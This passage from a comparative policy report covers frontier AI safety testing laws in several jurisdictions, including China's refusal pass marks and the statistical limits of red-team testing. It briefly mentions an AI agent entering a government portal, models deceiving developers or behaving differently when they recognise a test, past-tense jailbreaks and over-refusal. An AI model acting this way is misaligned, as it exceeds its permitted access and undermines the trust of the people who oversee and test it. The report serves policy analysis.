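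The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and California's AB 1 would similarly embed evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable if their models harm third parties through unintended actions, which would give developers a financial reason to test more thoroughly. The act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

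The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

### Disclosure first, or required tests now?

The main defence of SB 53 is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good testing rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and 12 co-authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

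The proposal is to trust developers to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but to require them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. For example, if several developers publish their biology tests, officials can compare the methods and later require the one that works best.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

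SB 53's weakness is verification, because officials have no right of access to the models. If a developer reports that a model failed to complete a hacking exercise, officials can't repeat the exercise with better tools to see whether the model would succeed.

Disclosure also works poorly if the law's definitions leave out the most useful information. SB 53 requires incident reports mainly for death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, there was no evidence of any of these. OpenAI probably would not have had to report it to California as a critical safety incident, even though regulators could learn from this kind of warning.

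Ziosi and co-authors accept some of this criticism. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, collect enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They describe SB 53 as a first step, so their disagreement with supporters of AB 1 is partly about timing.

A law can require testing without prescribing today's methods. Massachusetts's amendment sets how often outside evaluators must assess a model and what access they get, but lets them choose the tests, so they could replace an outdated hacking exercise without waiting for legislators to amend the law. Their reports would also give supporters of disclosure the evidence they want, from people who don't decide when the model goes on sale.

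## China and South Korea: a pre-launch assessment and a compute-based safety duty

As of 5 December 2026, China and South Korea both have national duties in force, but the duties address different harms. Since 15 August 2023, China has required public generative AI services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The test sets exact sample sizes and pass marks, but it mainly checks the content a model produces, including political content.

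South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is about $20,000, but the government is generally not imposing fines yet.

### Which services China assesses

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a model that a laboratory uses only internally needs no assessment.

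Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't define this phrase. A chatbot that discusses any subject with millions of people is the clearest example of such a service. A program that turns a factory's sensor readings into maintenance notes would probably not be covered.

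The government narrowed the duty before adopting it. The draft would have required all providers to apply for an assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

Article 17 sets no deadline, but it refers to 2018 state rules that require a provider to submit its assessment report before launch.

### The technical standard

The measures don't specify what the assessment must contain. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, first set this out in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard with mostly the same numerical requirements, took effect on 1 November 2025.

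The "T" in the standard's name means it is recommended, so departing from it isn't automatically illegal. But the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), is meant to support the filing process, and a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to complete a filing. Some of the companies that have to meet the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

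The tests look for 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
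| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance |

The provider starts with the training data. It takes a random sample from each source before collecting the data and another afterwards. If more than 5% of the content shows any of the first 29 risks, it must not use the source. It then filters all the data and tests what remains, before moving on to the model:

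| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
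| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The provider draws the questions from banks that it compiles itself and must update at least once a month. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum of 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can decide which risks the other 870 cover. The two refusal banks must each contain at least 500 questions.

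The content test covers only the model's raw output, so a provider can't pass by adding a filter that deletes bad answers before users see them.

The assessment includes questions the model must not refuse, because a chatbot could otherwise avoid producing forbidden content by refusing everything. These questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A chatbot must, for example, help a pupil with homework on how the National People's Congress works, but refuse to write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the system.

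### Example: a chatbot that refuses too much

Suppose a company tests a text chatbot with the smallest permitted samples. Its training data passes, with 3,888 of 4,000 items acceptable to the human checkers (97.2%) and 98.4% of the larger sample acceptable to the software. The company then needs three attempts to get the model through:

| Test | Pass mark | First version | Second version | Third version |
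|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, checked by people | At least 900 | 938 | 921 | 926 |
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, checked by software | At least 900 | 929 | 915 | 918 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it must refuse | At least 285 | 291 | 282 | 286 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it must not refuse | At most 15 | 24 | 11 | 14 |
| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version produces little forbidden content, but it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. The company trains it to refuse less often, but the second version answers too many questions it should refuse. The third version barely meets all the requirements. With 300 questions, the margin of error on its 4.7% refusal rate is about 2.4 percentage points, so its true rate could well be above the 5% limit.

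A more serious weakness is that the pass marks apply to all the risks combined. If the company includes only the minimum number of questions on terrorism and extremism (50 of 2,000 in the main bank and 20 of 500 in the bank of questions the model should refuse), random samples would contain about 25 and 12 of them. A model that answered all of these harmfully but made no other mistakes would still pass both tests, scoring 97.5% on content and 96% on refusals.

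The company also knows the questions in advance. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The model could learn to handle those questions without becoming much safer on others.

### What the Chinese tests leave out

Zou's *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* describes the measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to break into a computer network, help make a pathogen or escape human control.

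The tests could still include some dangerous requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, which might fall under the category of other content prohibited by law. But the test would show only whether the model refused, not what it could do without its safeguards.

The standard also requires some security testing. Providers must regularly audit their code for vulnerabilities and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. They must also monitor users' inputs for attacks.

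The 2024 document went slightly further on dangerous capabilities. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard doesn't repeat the passage. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government-backed document from September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no pass marks.

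China's system shows that a government can write a precise test and apply it to many services. Doing the same for dangerous capabilities would be harder. A checker can usually tell whether an answer contains pornography or an insult to an ethnic group, but judging whether an answer would help someone build a biological weapon takes rare expertise. A 90% pass mark would also make no sense if one bad answer could contribute to thousands of deaths.

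### Who reviews the results

Under TC260-003, a provider can assess its own service or hire an outside assessor. If it does its own assessment, its legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for the legal part must sign the report, though one person can sometimes sign in two roles. The report states for each requirement whether the service meets it.

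Failing a requirement doesn't automatically prevent a provider from filing. The provider can show that a different measure is just as safe, or explain how it will meet the requirement later. It submits the report with its filing, and the regulator decides whether that is good enough.

That regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China. Press reports in 2024 described officials putting their own questions to models during the review, so a provider may face questions it hasn't seen before. An app that simply calls a model already on file goes through a separate registration with a local office.

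By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai. Foreign companies can also file. In November, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

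In practice, filing works much like an approval, because a service that needs a filing can't lawfully launch without one. The regulator can also inspect a service later, and under Article 19 the provider must then explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help.

### What happens to unregistered services

A service that is already online must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. This helps users and officials notice a service that has not been filed or registered.

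Article 21 refers to the penalties in existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Article 20 provides for "technical measures" against services from outside mainland China that break the rules. In practice, this can mean blocking them.

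China used these powers in 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration ran a campaign against AI misuse whose targets included unregistered services. The agency reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase. That figure includes products with other problems, such as apps that create fake nude images, so it doesn't show how often providers are punished only for failing to register.

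### When South Korea's duty applies

South Korea's duty starts from the model's size and potential for harm, whether or not it could influence public opinion. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act covers a system only if it meets three conditions in the act's decree, which 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an article from ZDNet Korea, sets out:

1. Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
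2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's, but the duty applies to a model above it only if the model also meets the other two conditions. A developer could argue, for example, that its large model is no longer among the most advanced.

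It isn't publicly known whether any model meets all three conditions. When the act took effect, the press reported that the government believed no existing model did, in Korea or abroad. Some models have probably exceeded the compute threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. But developers rarely publish such figures, and the other two conditions leave the ministry room for judgement.

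The act can apply to developers abroad if their conduct affects the Korean market, as the law firm explains in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A foreign company with no office in Korea may have to appoint a local representative. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, this applies if the company meets any of these thresholds:

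- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year

### What Korean developers must do and submit

A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of all this work to the minister of science and ICT. A draft notice that Baker Botts describes adds detail on each step and sets time limits for reporting.

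Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that meets all three conditions. It identifies cyberattacks as a risk, tests the model on hacking exercises and finds that the model can break into poorly protected company networks. The developer then limits access to the model's hacking abilities, repeats the exercises to check that the limits work and reports this to the ministry. After release, it looks for signs that users have got around the limits.

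The Korean duty covers dangers that the Chinese standard leaves out, but it is much less specific about tests. The act doesn't set a number of hacking exercises or a score at which a model is too dangerous to release.

The act has separate duties for "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in hiring, lending and health care. A system can fall under both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Providers must check before launch whether their system is high-impact. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column, contrasts a program that corrects typing errors in CVs with one that scores and ranks applicants. The second is more likely to count as high-impact, even if the decision is formally made by a manager who always follows the ranking. Providers of high-impact systems must manage the risks, be able to explain the main criteria behind the results and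 protect users.

### Small fines and a grace period

The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, or about $20,300, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue. A frontier developer could easily spend more than the maximum fine on testing a single model.

A developer that skips its risk assessment wouldn't face this fine immediately. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, violating a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine, but not failing to assess risks. The ministry would first have to order the developer to carry out the assessment, and could fine it only if it disobeyed.

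The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which could cost a company with many Korean customers far more than the fine. But if a foreign developer with few customers in Korea ignored the order, the fine alone would give it little reason to comply.

The government is not yet imposing even these penalties. In December 2025, the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised a grace period for fines, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The grace period runs from January 2026 until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

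Sources disagree about what the ministry can do in the meantime. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* says that only fines are paused, and that inspections and corrective orders are still possible. The International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally postponing investigations too, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Both accounts could be right if the ministry still has these powers but has chosen not to use them in ordinary cases. Either way, developers already have to comply with Article 32.

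The ministry also plans to give companies advice and money for safety certification and impact assessments, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

### Pressure to change the Korean law

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy experts, argues that the government used the decree to delay the law's consequences and limit its reach. This is a fair description of the frontier duty, which may not apply to any model and carries only a small fine. But the act gives the ministry a legal right to the results of a developer's risk work, which Britain's AISI still lacks. If a model clearly meets the conditions, officials won't have to negotiate for those results.

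Supporters can also point out that Korea acted early. The September news report *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) compares Korea's threshold with American AI executives' calls for external safety checks whenever models reach certain levels of capability. The comparison is limited because Korea's threshold is based on training computation, not capability.

Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 strengthened measures to promote AI, including its use in the public sector, according to a second lawyer's column, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026). Some members of the National Assembly want stricter safety rules. Members introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Another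 would require companies to limit what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

The first bill could extend the safety duty to a dangerous model that Article 32 misses, much as the European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold. But penalties would still be weak if the maximum fine stayed at 30 million won, which a large developer could pay from a few minutes' revenue.

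## Scope and enforcement compared

As of 5 December 2026, only the EU both requires frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities and can impose large fines on those that don't. China can keep a service off the market, but mainly because of the content the service produces. South Korea's duty covers dangerous capabilities, but its fines are very small and mostly on hold. The UK, Australia and Canada have no such duty in force, so their columns below largely describe voluntary practice or proposals.

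| | EU | UK | Australia | Canada | US, China and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force and enforceable for frontier models; high-risk systems from December 2027 | Voluntary; cyber security bill not yet law | Announced | Bill C-34 in committee | US: state disclosure law in force in California. China: in force. Korea: in force, fines mostly paused |
| Who is bound | Providers of models and of high-risk systems | No developer; the bill's regulations could bind users of AI agents and perhaps suppliers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Operators of popular chatbots | US: large frontier developers. China: providers of public services. Korea: developers of very large systems |
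| Trigger | 10^25 FLOP or designation; a listed use or regulated product | Loss of control over an AI agent | "Frontier" status, not yet defined | User numbers, not yet set, or designation | US: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. China: influence on public opinion. Korea: 10^26 FLOP and two other conditions |
| Who tests | Developer; outsiders too by default under the Code | AISI, by agreement | Australian AI Safety Institute, perhaps others | Operator, if it chooses to test | US and Korea: developer. China: provider or a hired assessor |
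| When | Before release and afterwards | Usually before release | Undecided | No fixed time | US: as the developer's framework promises. China: before launch. Korea: throughout the system's life |
| Standard | State of the art; preset thresholds for high-risk systems | None in law | Undecided | "Adequate" measures | US: developer's own framework. China: numerical pass marks. Korea: no pass mark |
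| Who sees the results | AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | AISI and the developer | Undecided | New regulator; the public gets a safety plan | US: the public, in summary. China: regulator. Korea: ministry |
| After a bad result | Developer decides on release; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Developer decides | Undecided | Regulator could order changes | US: developer decides. China: regulator can refuse the filing. Korea: ministry can order changes or suspension |
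| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None for frontier models | "Significant", no figure | 3% of revenue or C$10 million | US: $1 million per violation in California. China: set by other laws. Korea: 30 million won |

The standards are most precise for the harms that are easiest to judge, such as the content China forbids, and least precise for dangerous capabilities.

Legal powers are also a poor guide to who has tested the most. AISI has no right of access, yet it has been testing unreleased models since 2024. The AI Office has had a right to evaluate models since August 2026 but has not announced any compulsory evaluations.

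### One company, two releases

Suppose an American company with an annual turnover of €20 billion offers a chatbot to the public in all seven jurisdictions. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and keeps its models' weights on its own servers. It trained its first model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and a later one with 3.6 × 10^26. To show the effect of training compute alone, assume that the rules of 5 December 2026 apply to both releases.

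The first model is in the more common compute range. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and only three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). The real numbers are probably higher because developers rarely publish their training compute.

For a model's first release in the EU, the company must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Its own staff run tests, and under the Code it also brings in outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The AI Office receives the results but doesn't approve the release. The Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model.

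China requires testing for models of any size. The company, or an assessor it hires, checks the training data, the model's answers and its refusals. The regulator sees the report, and the chatbot can't lawfully launch until the filing is complete.

No other jurisdiction requires tests for this model. AISI and the American government can ask for access, but the company may refuse. The model is below the 10^26 threshold in California and South Korea, but the company becomes a frontier developer under Californian law as soon as it starts training the second model. If it starts before it releases the first model, it must already have a published safety framework.

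In the EU, the legal duties are the same for a second release ten times the size of the first. In practice, the company would find it harder to avoid outside evaluation by arguing that the new model is "similarly safe or safer". China's tests, sample sizes and pass marks also stay the same.

California now requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and to carry out any tests it promises in its framework. The company chooses who runs the tests, and the law gives state officials no power to stop the release.

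South Korea's duty applies if the model also meets the act's two other conditions. The company must then assess and reduce the risks itself and send the results to the science ministry, which can order changes or suspend the service. In the UK, Australia and Canada, the second release creates no more testing duties than the first.

The maximum fines for this company differ enormously:

| Jurisdiction | Largest fine | Share of turnover |
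|---|---|---|
| EU | €600 million | 3% |
| California, second model only | $1 million per violation | Less than 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, after their laws take effect | $3 million for a repeat violation | Less than 0.015% |
| South Korea, second model only | 30 million won (about $20,300) | About 0.0001% |
| Canada, if C-34 passes unchanged | €600 million, or €1 billion for a criminal offence | 3% or 5% |
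| China | No single maximum in the AI measures | Depends on other laws |
| UK and Australia | None in force | None |

The company would have to commit several hundred violations in California to risk as large a penalty as it does for one in the EU. From 2027, Illinois will also charge large developers $1,000 a day, or at most $366,000 a year, if they operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. That is a small sum for a company of this size.

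Canada's bill has penalties as large as the EU's, but for failing to protect chatbot users, not for failing to test for dangerous capabilities.

Fines based on turnover grow with the company, while a fixed fine deters it less as it grows. But the EU's maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a €15 million fine could ruin a small developer whose model crosses the threshold.

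Losing a market can cost more than a fine. If the company earned 10% of its turnover in the EU, withdrawing all its products there for six months would cost it about €1 billion in sales.

### Regulating the model or its use

Rules for models can catch dangers that follow a model into every product built on it. A model that can break into company networks may do so whether a bank or a games studio uses it. Rules for specific uses catch errors that depend on the context. For example, testing a model's hacking ability will not reveal that a hospital's triage program underrates the urgency of heart attacks in women.

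The EU has legislated for both. Canada's bill covers one kind of product, and China's measures cover public services. The British clause mainly covers agents already in use, for instance at an energy company.

That company can test how an agent behaves on its network, but it can't retrain the underlying model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a similar criticism of British law in general, saying it doesn't target those who create AI systems. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible. This is usually the developer for dangerous capabilities, but a hospital using a triage program also has to check the results on its own patients.

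Rules for models need a way to cover small but dangerous ones. The Commission can designate such a model itself. CSIS describes an abandoned provision of California's SB 53 that would have had the attorney general report risks from smaller developers to the legislature, which would then have needed to pass a new law to cover them. This process would have been more democratic but much slower.

Which risks a law covers matters as much as which models it covers. A developer that sells only in the United States could leave out large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, both of which the EU's Code covers, without breaking the state laws.

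### Self-testing and outside testing

None of the seven jurisdictions has a law in force that requires outsiders to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. The EU's Code comes closest, but it is voluntary and has exceptions.

Those exceptions followed a heated debate. According to CSIS, the industry complained that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The industry was right about the text, since Article 55 requires evaluations without specifying who must perform them, but that doesn't resolve Bengio's objection about incentives.

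CSIS suggests some American state legislators may be willing to go further than the EU on this point. Illinois is a weak example because its audits cover only compliance. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would also require third-party evaluation, but it was not close to approval in mid-2026. Australia could go further than the EU if it gives its institute the right to test every frontier model.

Requiring developers to test may matter more than who does the testing. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in its 2025 AI Safety Index that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, as CSIS notes. The others may have tested without reporting it. EU law would require all seven to test any model with systemic risk that they sold there, and to show the AI Office how they tested it.

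### Seeing the results and stopping a release

Suppose AISI finds, a week before the second release, that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the company's own tests suggest that it can't. In the UK, the company can release the model anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

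The company could also launch the model in the EU. The Commission could then order it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model if an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern. China's regulator could block the launch, but its standard tests wouldn't cover this danger.

The UK is instead preparing to respond to harm after it occurs. In October, Narayan announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. It could limit the damage if an agent shut down part of a hospital's network, for example, but it wouldn't give ministers the power to keep similar agents off the market.

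In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, which showed that a government can stop a model without a testing law. Political support for such powers has changed quickly. A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 found that proposals for a "kill switch", a way to shut down a model completely, had lost support since California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047. By November, California's government was recommending an emergency shutdown power.

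### Foreign developers, open weights and internal models

The EU's duties apply to foreign developers that place models on the EU market, and South Korea's apply to foreign developers whose conduct affects the Korean market. Australia intends to cover companies operating there, while Canada's bill would cover chatbots that the public in Canada can use.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says most of the leading models are made by American and Chinese firms beyond the UK's jurisdiction. This overstates the limits on Parliament's power, since the cyber security bill also applies to firms established abroad, but it is a fair warning that such rules are hard to enforce.

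Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that Australia's regulator will be effective only if the country joins the frontier AI supply chain. She reportedly wants to attract training computation to Australia and sees copyright licensing as the main barrier. Large data centres would give Australia more bargaining power, but a regulator can be effective without being part of the supply chain. The EU can apply its rules to models trained elsewhere because developers want European customers. OpenAI has said it will work with the Australian government on drafting the law, so it doesn't appear to be planning to leave, though that could change once there is a bill.

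**Open weights.** If the company published the first model's weights for anyone to download, the EU's testing duty would still apply, but an order to withdraw the model would be much less effective. Canada's bill wouldn't cover the company if it only published weights, and the UK could hardly designate it as a critical supplier. China's measures probably wouldn't apply until someone used the weights to offer a public service.

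This gap matters most for models from developers that have little to lose in the country concerned. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap Chinese open-weight models to spread, and warns that systems from abroad could become widely embedded in the economy. A British hospital might run such a model on its own computers without dealing with the developer. The government could regulate the hospital, but it would be too late to test the model before release.

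According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, if their computation cost at least $5 million. Concern about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 probably prompted this rule. Legislators dropped it, likely because developers could use other methods to make small, powerful models.

**Internal models.** Suppose the company uses the second model to write software for six months before releasing the model. California would normally receive two confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The EU's AI Office might know about the model, because the company must notify it of models that reach the threshold, but the full report is due only at release. If the company never released the model, the EU's testing duty would not apply.

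The UK and Canada have no specific duty for internal models, and China's measures exclude such models. South Korea's duty applies throughout a system's life, but the ministry would struggle to enforce it for a model that a foreign company never offered in Korea. Australia's planned security controls would cover internal models, but its evaluation duty might not.

### Using the same tests in several jurisdictions

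The company can reuse much of its work on severe risks. For example, it might test the second model, with its safeguards switched off, on 200 hacking exercises and let outside evaluators repeat the hardest ones. It can put the detailed results in its report to the AI Office, publish a summary in California and send the findings to the Korean ministry. It could also share them with AISI, and later with Australia's regulator if the law there allows it.

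Designing the tests for the EU would make sense because its standard is the most demanding. California requires only that a test match the company's own framework, but the EU's AI Office can ask whether it was state of the art. Much of this work may already be routine, since a 2025 Oxford University study cited by CSIS found a great deal of alignment between companies' safety frameworks and the EU's Code.

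CSIS attributes this convergence to the same companies, experts and civil society groups being involved on both sides of the Atlantic, not to Europe exporting its rules. That makes tests easier to share, but it also means the common requirements are the minimum these groups could accept.

Reporting takes more coordination than testing. The EU's Code allows as little as two days to report some incidents. From 2027, New York will allow 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company subject to all three would need one internal procedure that meets the shortest deadline for each kind of incident.

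Results from other tests can't be reused in another jurisdiction. The hacking exercises don't measure whether a chatbot refuses the questions on China's list, and the Chinese tests can't replace an assessment of dangerous capabilities. If the company retrains the model to pass in China, some of its earlier results may no longer hold for the new version. Canada's bill would require safeguards for users in crisis, which the company would have to test with simulated conversations. In the EU, a business that builds a CV-screening program on the model will have to test that program separately for bias and errors.

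American export controls could hinder testing even where the tests match. If the Commerce Department imposed controls like those of June 2026 on the second model, the company might need an American licence before letting the AI Office or AISI test the model.

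## How far required tests can be relied on

Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show it is safe. A developer can therefore run every test the law requires and still leave the regulator unsure whether the model is safe. This matters most in the EU, where developers' duty to test frontier models is in force and enforceable as of 5 December 2026. It also matters in California, where current law lets developers choose their own tests.

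### Why test results may not predict behaviour in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once people use it.

Some tests measure the wrong thing. In a multiple-choice biology exam, a model may find the right answer by ruling out implausible options, so its score overstates what it could do in a laboratory. Users also do things that testers don't foresee. For example, researchers got around models' safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

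The report cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable models. Another study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

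The first study exposes a weakness in the EU's Code of Practice, which exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from external evaluation partly on the basis of benchmark scores. If a model differs in other ways that increase the risk, its developer might discover this only by testing for those differences. Bad medical advice isn't necessarily a systemic risk, but a change of tone could plausibly also make a model more manipulative, and the Code does cover manipulation.

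### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

Suppose testers ask a chatbot 300 times, in different ways, for help with making a nerve agent. If it gives usable instructions once, they know that its safeguards can fail. If it refuses every time, they know much less. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, the probability that all n attempts fail is:

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of attempts to get harmful instructions from a model succeed, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is about 5%. So after 300 refusals in a row, testers still can't rule out a success rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if 10,000 people tried once each, about 100 of them would get the instructions. After n refusals in a row, the highest success rate that testers can't rule out is roughly 3/n, so they would need about 30,000 refusals to lower it to one in 10,000.

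Even this assumes that attackers word their requests as the testers did. If none of the 300 requests used the past tense, attackers who phrase theirs that way might succeed almost every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly if testers had limited access or resources.

The number of attempts also affects tests of what a model can do. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking exercise each time it tries:

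| Attempts at each exercise | Share of exercises it can expect to solve at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 30 | 96% |

Developers count successful attacks on their models in different ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic reported the success rate of single attempts for Claude Opus 4.7, while OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts for GPT-5.5. Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts for Muse Spark. Each method can be reasonable, because some attackers can keep trying and others set off an alarm at the first failure. But a regulator that sees only the percentages could wrongly conclude that one model is more dangerous than another when the developers only counted differently.

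Test results depend partly on the tools a model is given, so a developer that tests a model without hacking software may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes good results less reliable.

### What developers disclose about their tests

Outsiders can't see most of developers' tests, so researchers often study what the companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

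The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. This weakens SB 53, because officials would struggle to prove that a developer had exceeded a limit its framework never defined.

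The study covers written promises, and a company may test better or worse than its framework suggests. Its criteria also differ from those of the EU's Code and SB 53, so a low score doesn't show a breach of either.

The Future of Life Institute also looked at the tests themselves. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence that the institute collected up to 3 June 2026. No company got better than a C+ for risk assessment, and some kinds of evidence were missing altogether:

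| Evidence about the company's flagship model | Companies that reported it |
|---|---|
| How testers drew out the model's full abilities | 5 of 9 |
| A controlled trial of whether the model helps people carry out dangerous tasks | 0 of 9 |
| A review of the company's own safety tests by independent experts | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic had run controlled trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not on Opus 4.7.

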